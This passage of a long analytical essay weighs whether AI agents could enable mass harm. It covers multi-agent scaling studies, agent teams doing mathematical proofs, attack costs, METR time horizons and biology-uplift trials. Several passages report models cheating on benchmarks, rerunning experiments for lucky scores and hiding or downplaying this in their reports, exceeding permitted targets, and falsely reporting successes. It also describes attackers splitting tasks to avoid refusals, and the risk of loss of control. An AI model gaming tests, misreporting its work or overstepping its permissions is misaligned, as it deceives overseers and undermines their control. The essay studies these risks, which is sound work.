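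Amdahl's formula also overestimates the speedup from adding workers, because it assumes that they don't slow each other down. Fred Brooks, a software engineer, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they all have to talk to each other. The number of pairs grows from 28 among eight workers to almost half a million among a thousand.

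In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for Brooks's effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents building eight kinds of web application. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while total token use rose with every increase in size. Tokens per agent don't measure how good the application was or how soon it was ready, and an agent might use few tokens because it had little to do, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best size for a team.

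### When teams beat single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where different agents could look into different sources at once, a team with a central coordinator scored 63 per cent against 35 per cent for a single agent, a relative gain of 81 per cent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, although only the third job was necessary.

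The effects on the other tests were mostly small or negative. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone, because there was less to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which used an older model, GPT-4.1, also reports gains on some tests and losses on others.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the share of tasks that teams of agents got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The study also reports that teams without central checking amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a coordinator, but those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause.

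Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a great deal since. They also kept the budget equal, comparing ten agents with one agent that had ten times as long to work. That test is stricter than the one a criminal faces, because a criminal with money to spare, or a deadline, may only care whether ten agents do better than one in the same amount of time.

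Even when a team of agents beats a single model, teamwork may not be the reason. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also try several times. In one of the studies, averaged over 14 pairings of model and test, five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for a single attempt. But a majority vote among the five agents before they debated was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate made them less accurate.

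Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves the fairly intuitive result that if all agents start with the same information, discussion adds none. Discussion can still be a good use of computing time, but so can trying again.

This finding is a weaker objection to the argument from misuse than it seems, because an attacker can gain from running a hundred agents separately, even if they never exchange a message. If anything, the gain is easier to get, since repeating an attempt takes less skill than designing a team of agents. The finding does undermine the idea of a "swarm" that is smarter than any of its members.

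Long tasks are different, and Anchan and Sen have a good explanation of why earlier studies disagree. An agent keeps a record of what it has seen and done, and it makes more mistakes as the record grows. Handing over to a fresh agent avoids this but loses whatever the handover note leaves out. Splitting the work therefore helps once a task is long enough. They measured both effects on a bookkeeping task and predicted that a chain of agents, each doing five steps, would overtake a single agent at about ten steps. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They tested only one model on one task, with nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the ten-step turning point is still a prediction.

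How someone divides the work also makes a large difference. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which six automatic methods of organising agents nearly always did worse than repeated attempts by a single model. In the same study, an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5. This fits the claim by Anthropic's researchers that orchestration separates dangerous users from ordinary ones. But the advantage may not last, because companies are building good orchestration into ordinary products. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that the coding company Cursor had older and newer versions of its agent teams build the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer version reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost, though Cursor sells such tools and so has an interest in the result.

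The futurist Ramez Naam is the most sceptical about very large numbers of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that more agents add speed, but that their gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. He admits that he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like. He may well be right to doubt that enough copies of a model could make AI improve itself without limit. But added speed would be enough for a criminal whose agent can already do the job.

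### The largest teams so far

The largest successes come from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, but dozens of agents did it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

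At first, the agents lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together effectively. They recovered when the researcher moved them to a platform he had helped design, which kept a shared map of the theorems and showed which ones were ready to prove.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second attempt, in which one agent led 999 others. This team had no special platform and no researcher steering it. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens.

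That is about nine times faster than before, but the extra agents don't account for all of the speedup. The second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The experiment is better evidence that a thousand agents can work on one project than of how much they speed it up. Anthropic gave each of the thousand agents its own small virtual machine because, when it put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

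OpenAI used about ten times as many agents on an unsolved problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that this can happen. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

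OpenAI's researchers worked to keep the copies from all failing in the same way. They gave groups different versions of the problem, with some looking for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later they passed the most useful ideas from group to group. They also moved agents from other problems to this one once it looked promising.

Neither company ran a single agent for the same total time as a comparison, and OpenAI was using a new model considerably stronger than its best public one. Nearly 100 of its agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. So nobody can say how much of the Navier–Stokes result was due to using 10,000 agents instead of, say, 500. But the result is evidence against the idea that very large teams simply become too confused to work.

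### Why automatic checking helps

Large teams of agents produce many wrong answers, and someone has to find the right ones. If 10,000 agents each hand in a result and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, and the person would have been better off with fewer agents. In the Fermat project, Lean checked the proofs, so a mistaken proof used some tokens but no human time, and agents could safely build on each other's work.

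The check does not have to be perfect. If 10 of the 10,000 results are right, and a program passes all 10 along with 1 per cent of the wrong ones, the person has about 110 results to look at, which takes around 18 hours.

Much of computer crime has a check like this, such as whether a password opens an account. When GTG-20006's agents rewrote malware to get past a security product, they could tell from the product's response whether they had succeeded. An attacker who tests a break-in on his own copy of a program can also fail many times without the victim noticing. Fraud has a slower check, which is whether the money arrives. By contrast, GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's findings by hand, which kept a person involved.

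Other malicious tasks have no quick test. No program can check whether a propaganda campaign will change an election result, or whether the police have noticed a terrorist plot. In work with physical materials, the test is an experiment, which takes equipment, skill and time. A thousand agents could write a thousand plans for such an experiment in an afternoon, but the person using them would still have to work out which one to try. The mathematical successes are therefore a good guide to what large teams of agents could do in hacking, but a rather poor guide to what they could do towards killing people by other means.

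### What a team costs

O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on demanding benchmarks, or about $35 per agent per hour. Agents in a large team can cost much less because they spend part of their time waiting. The second Fermat team wrote about 2 billion tokens. At $40 per million, that is $80,000, or a little under $3 per agent per hour, excluding the cost of the tokens the agents read.

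Whole projects cost a lot for a private person but little for an organisation. A model comparable to the one used in the first Fermat project costs $50 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, so the project's 6 billion tokens would have cost a customer about $300,000. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician in the title, had received £1 million for a five-year project to do the same thing with people. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Fable's current price, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote would cost $5.2 million.

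The table uses $3 and $35 per hour as rough limits. The budgets are assumptions.

| Who pays | Budget | At $3 per agent-hour | At $35 per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | 100 agents for 17 hours | 100 agents for an hour and a half |
| A criminal gang | $1 million | 1,000 agents for two weeks | 1,000 agents for 29 hours |
| A state | $1 billion | 10,000 agents for nearly four years | 10,000 agents for four months |

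An individual with savings can therefore run a hundred agents for an evening, or a handful for several weeks. A gang could pay for its million with two ransoms of the size the 2025 extortionist demanded. A state can also run models on its own computers, where no company sees what they do.

Individuals can do better than the table suggests. Anthropic's researchers used three ordinary consumer subscriptions to produce a computer-checked proof of a smaller theorem in three days. Weaker models cost less, and many crimes don't need the best one. Detection may be a larger obstacle than cost, since an unknown customer who buys a thousand agents is easy to notice.

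People who use stolen keys avoid both paying for agents and opening an account in their own name, as the French-speaking activist did. Some victims of such theft were charged $100,000 a day. At $35 an hour per agent, that would keep about 120 agents running around the clock until someone noticed the charges.

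## Can one reason from today's agents to much more capable ones?

The agents that criminals and spies used in 2025 and 2026 mostly stole data. To get from there to mass killing, the argument needs its two forecasts, that agents will become much more capable (premise 3) and that their help will extend to means of mass killing (premise 4). Extrapolating from today's agents sounds like one step, but it can mean any of three inferences:

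- More of the same: future agents will do what agents already do, but faster, more cheaply and in larger numbers.
- New abilities: they will do things with computers that no attacker can do now.
- A new domain: they will be as useful for work with physical materials as for work on a computer.

A ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours. Misuse of more capable agents could differ from this case in scale, ability or domain. A larger scale would mean a thief doing the same to 400 companies in an afternoon. A new ability would be breaking into an organisation whose systems have so far kept everyone out, including states. A new domain would be an agent guiding the thief through making a weapon.

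The inference that current kinds of misuse will increase is by far the safest of the three. It would probably hold even if models stopped improving, because prices are falling and criminals learn from one another. But it covers only theft and spying. A hundred thousand stolen passwords are not evidence that an agent would be useful in a laboratory, so the other two inferences need separate support.

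### Carlini's spectrum

Carlini orders the dangers of AI by how capable models would have to be to cause them. In March 2025 he thought that large-scale phishing needed models not much better than those of the time, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. He places individuals using AI to make a biological weapon, and AIs eliminating humanity for reasons of their own, much further along. He calls these extremes "just another point on the same spectrum", and thinks they are less likely than the nearer harms and would come after them.

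Carlini is partly asking people who worry about jobs and people who worry about extinction to stop fighting each other and become allies. He also claims that most of the harms on his list have a common cause, which is cheap help that works without rest or scruples. That claim seems right, though incomplete.

The objection is that harm need not grow in proportion to ability. Harm from phishing adds up, so a model that deceives twice as many people does about twice the damage. A weapon, however, works only if every stage of the project succeeds. Suppose a project has ten stages, and a person with an agent's help gets each one right with probability *p*. The chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.1 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent, 11 per cent when *p* is 80 per cent, and 60 per cent when *p* is 95 per cent. As the agent steadily improves, the harm therefore stays near zero for a long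 time and then rises steeply.

Now suppose that the agent cannot help with one of the ten stages, because it takes skilled hands, and that the person has a 5 per cent chance of completing that stage alone. On these invented numbers, the person's chance of producing the weapon can never exceed 5 per cent, however good the agent becomes at the other nine stages.

The calculation is as much of a problem for people who are reassured by the absence of catastrophes so far. Carlini expects lesser harms to give warning of greater ones. He admits that this assumes a "slow takeoff", a fairly long period between the first generally capable models and dangerously superhuman ones, and writes that his argument would fail if that period lasted only days or weeks. But in a project with many stages, the warning could be short even if models improved gradually.

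Hacking already provides one example of a model's abilities growing more than the harm done with them. Carlini wrote that attackers could cause "mass havoc" if models learned to find unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on, and to factor very large numbers quickly. Claude helped the French-speaking activist exploit one unknown flaw. That is much less than Carlini had in mind, but it was a real advance, and the campaign still ended in break-ins rather than havoc. The activist had narrow aims, and a model's ability doesn't change what its user wants.

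### How fast agents have improved

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which the non-profit organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

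METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time the task takes a person, the curve has the form

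chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With β at 1, a value chosen only to keep the sums easy, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, since measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A thief who can try again may be content with an agent that succeeds half the time. A plotter whose first failure brings the police needs an agent that almost never fails, and the headline figure is a bad guide to that.

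METR put the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by then models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

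Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that continued for two years, a 40-hour horizon would reach 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. With METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, it would reach only about 430 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work, so a forecast depends heavily on which period's trend is extended.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

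Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

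Very capable models are hard to measure. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few long tasks that the model could not complete. Cheating made measurement even harder when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

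Models' hacking ability has grown quickly too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models were completing about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench, so that test can no longer show how much better later models are.

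All this is good evidence that there will be more misuse of the kinds already seen. It also supports the slightly stronger claim that amateurs will be able to do what only professionals could do before. It is weaker evidence for abilities beyond those of any present attacker, because METR grades tasks by how long they take people, and a break-in that nobody can manage has no human completion time to measure.

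Mathematics provides better evidence for such abilities. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents shows that agents can surpass the best human work in at least one field. In both mathematics and hacking, a computer can often check immediately whether an attempt has worked, so it would be surprising if agents surpassed people in mathematics but never in hacking.

### Work that no program can mark

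The extrapolation to new domains has the weakest support. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and take place entirely on a computer. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A proponent can reply that agents in the weaker fields are only delayed. If their horizons are a hundred times shorter than those of today's programming agents and grow tenfold a year, they will reach today's programming level in two years. This assumes that the same trend holds for that work, which a critic doubts.

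The critic has a plausible reason. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. Experiments with living material often take days or weeks, so reinforcement learning may improve agents' laboratory advice much less than it improved their programming.

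METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

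Agents also do worse at ordinary office work than their test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

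A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take only a year and a half at the recent pace if performance on real work improved as fast as test scores. Naam argues that it doesn't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That is only four months, and he is comparing against other people's projections, not METR's direct measurements. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for a critic to use, because it concerns the growth rate and not just the starting point.

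Epoch AI's own test is the clearest case of agents falling short. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). People had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither agent had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of time on specialised processors for experiments and no internet access.

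On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch accounted for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both having ideas and carrying them out.

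That finding is more relevant to misuse than the 15 per cent figure. People have killed with known weapons, so a would-be killer doesn't need to discover anything, but he does need to carry out difficult work. If a model with a method in its memory can't fully reproduce the results on a computer, a published recipe and a helpful agent may not be enough in a laboratory either. However, Epoch tested only one method, and many crimes require less skill than matching a good research paper. Owen and Bye also call progress "exceptionally fast".

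An agent can also be very useful without being able to do the whole job. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up progress at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the increase.

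If that estimate is right, the trends behind premise 3 could become steeper. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is compatible with Epoch's test, because people, criminals as much as researchers, can work twice as fast with an assistant that would fail if left alone.

### Forecasts that turned out wrong

In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Carlini, who then worked at Google, went to a dinner OpenAI held on the dangers to argue that its caution was unreasonable. Six years later he wrote that GPT-2 had "caused exactly zero damage to anyone". But he thinks he was right for the wrong reason, because GPT-2 was harmless only through incompetence and he had missed a valid point made by people who worried about its successors.

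By 2023, people often replied to such worries that a language model gives a malicious person nothing they couldn't find with a web search. Carlini cites some support for this from RAND, an American research institute, which found that the models it tested gave people planning a biological attack no advantage over the internet alone. RAND warned that later models might give one. In hacking, the claim is now false, since no search engine could have found the activist an exploit for an undocumented flaw. The answer for biology depends on the results of laboratory trials.

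Both mistakes come from failing to distinguish a current model from its successors. People who feared GPT-2 itself treated it as if it already had the abilities of later models, while those who relied on the comparison with web search assumed that later models would stay weak. Tests of a current model are good evidence about that model, but they need to be repeated for the next one.

Numerical forecasts have done only slightly better. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March she considered this much too cautious and guessed more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, well above her first guess and well below her second, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early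 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 from its pace of about tenfold a year, but it had not slowed by November.

So within a year, a well-informed forecaster missed by a factor of about two in both directions on the kind of task with the best data. Premise 4 is about a longer period and a kind of work that METR's software tasks don't cover, so a confident forecast of either success or failure would be hard to justify.

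Cotra also suggests how agents might manage very large projects without having very long time horizons. A job that takes one person an hour is hard to split up, but a job that takes a year usually consists of many shorter ones. If that were always true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If part of a malicious project has to be done in a laboratory, dividing up the rest also doesn't make that part any easier.

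### Would a more capable agent obey?

The argument from misuse assumes that the agent does what its user wants. Carlini makes this assumption openly when he writes that language models "have no morals" and would send one fraudulent email after another if an attacker told them to. He expects that training models to refuse such requests will fail, partly because people find tricks that get around it and partly because models are gullible. A person who wants to repair a flaw and a person who wants to exploit it can ask for help in the same words, and the model usually has no other information about them.

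Greater capability could affect misuse in different ways. A more capable agent might refuse more often because it notices that several innocent-looking jobs add up to a crime. But GTG-1002 prevented this by giving each instance only a small piece of the attack, and even a very intelligent agent can't act on facts it has no way of learning. A more capable agent might equally believe the cover story and carry out the crime more competently. Or it might do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

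An agent given a request can refuse, obey or do something else, and the probabilities of the three add up to 100 per cent. Evidence that agents often do something else is therefore evidence against the simplest picture of misuse, in which a criminal gives orders and the agents carry them out. If a plan has a hundred stages and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of following its instructions at each, the whole plan goes as the criminal intended about 37 per cent of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because what happens instead could be worse than what the criminal intended.

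Developers want agents that follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and these aims conflict in training. Developers train an agent to obey by rewarding it for doing what the user asks, whatever it would otherwise have done, and to refuse by rewarding it for putting its own judgement of the user's purpose above the user's words. An agent trained only to obey would help a poisoner, while one trained too heavily to refuse turns away honest security researchers, which Tentler says models often do. An agent that resists its user when its judgement is right may also resist when its judgement is wrong.

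Developers can reduce the conflict by ranking the people an agent takes instructions from, so that the developer's rules override the user's requests. The agent can then be obedient and still refuse the poisoner. But whoever controls the rules decides what the agent will do, and that could be someone who has stolen the model or retrained an open-weight one.

Recent tests contain many examples of agents going beyond what people asked of them. Sol cheated in METR's tests, and in Epoch's experiment both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky results that would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

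OpenAI designed a further test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

In these examples, the agents went too far in trying to complete the task or score well on it. Nothing in them suggests that the agents had a separate plan. Such an agent may help a criminal by getting past obstacles that would have stopped a more scrupulous agent, but it may also report successes that never happened, as Claude did to the operators of GTG-1002.

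The drop from 48 per cent to zero is evidence that a more capable model need not be harder to control, at least in behaviour that its developer tests for. But a model that never failed in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 agents facing such a task would go out of bounds.

Misuse can also turn into loss of control. An extortionist might tell an agent to copy one company's files, and the agent might then spread to other companies against his wishes, with nobody able to stop it.

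Misuse and loss of control require different evidence. The danger of misuse depends on how much agents help, how many people want to do harm and how well safeguards work. The danger of loss of control depends on what agents do when nobody wants them to do harm, and whether people can shut them down. The number of would-be mass killers matters much less for loss of control, because an agent acting against everyone's wishes could do harm without them. The thefts of 2025 and 2026 are little evidence of loss of control, since the agents mostly did what the thieves told them to do.

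## Does AI help people carry out biological attacks?

The claim that AI's help will extend to means of mass killing (premise 4) rests mostly on biology. A poison harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants ten times as many victims needs roughly ten times as much of it. A contagious disease, however, spreads without further work by the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection (2²⁰). Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but by then many may have died.

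Amodei fears biological attacks most, partly because a disease starts spreading at once, while detection, vaccines and treatment take time to organise. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and the other skilled attackers he discusses never used a contagious agent, because even they could not make or obtain one.

The argument is also easiest to doubt in biology. An attack involves planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and release, and only the planning can be done entirely on a computer. Laboratory work is slow because organisms take time to grow. It also requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

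Every stage of a biological attack has to succeed, so a better plan is of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. Evidence about planning is therefore not enough to show that AI helps people carry out attacks.

### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on written questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. That summer, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a trial to test whether such a model could help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

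For eight weeks, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants could not ask another person for help.

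The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This one-person difference could easily be chance.

The other results were a little more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

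After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a slight hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold gain. They estimated the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent.

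The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that there probably wasn't a large effect as of mid-2025, and that seems right.

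The completion rates are a poor guide to a real plotter's chances of success. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a plotter would face more obstacles than they did. But their 39 four-hour sessions add up to less than four weeks of full-time work, and a plotter could keep trying for years.

### A study on computers

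A second study, also published in February 2026, had a much more worrying result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biological weapons. The novices worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

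Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. The sample was also small, though even the bottom of the interval is a large effect. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 people with scientific training did the programming tasks.

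The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people are still learning how to use the models. If so, the same models could become more useful to novices as they learn.

### How both results can be true

The simplest explanation is that one study tested answers and the other tested laboratory work. A test question already describes the problem in technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's advice makes sense and then carry it out. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models had no images of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy than to read about.

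*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) makes a similar point about a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It criticizes most discussion for treating uplift as a test score, although a novice can still fail when following a correct written procedure.

However, lack of manual skill doesn't explain all the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One of the trial's tasks began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so poor technique seemed to have stopped the rest.

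But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and the models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, which is about twice the 21 per cent from the original count.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the 29 who did choose correctly may have been more careful than the others and so better at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models than about those it tested, though only a repeat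 could show by how much.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the models of mid-2025 might already provide substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He based this on Anthropic's own measurements. The Active Site trial tested models of the same generation, and its interval for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling. This result doesn't refute his estimate, because Anthropic's tests covered other kinds of work, such as planning how to acquire a weapon. But the trial was much larger than earlier uplift studies, some of which had eight to ten participants.

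Tripling a very small chance leaves it very small. If a novice working alone would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, a novice with AI would succeed three times in 10,000. How much that increase matters depends on how many people try.

Amodei argues that, without safeguards, models are approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. He is replying to sceptics who told him that models could supply theory but could not guide anyone through the whole process. He compares the model to technical support that would guide a person of average ability through a long procedure over weeks or months, helping to find and fix each mistake. If that worked, the person could rely on the model instead of needing an expert's experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI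 Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

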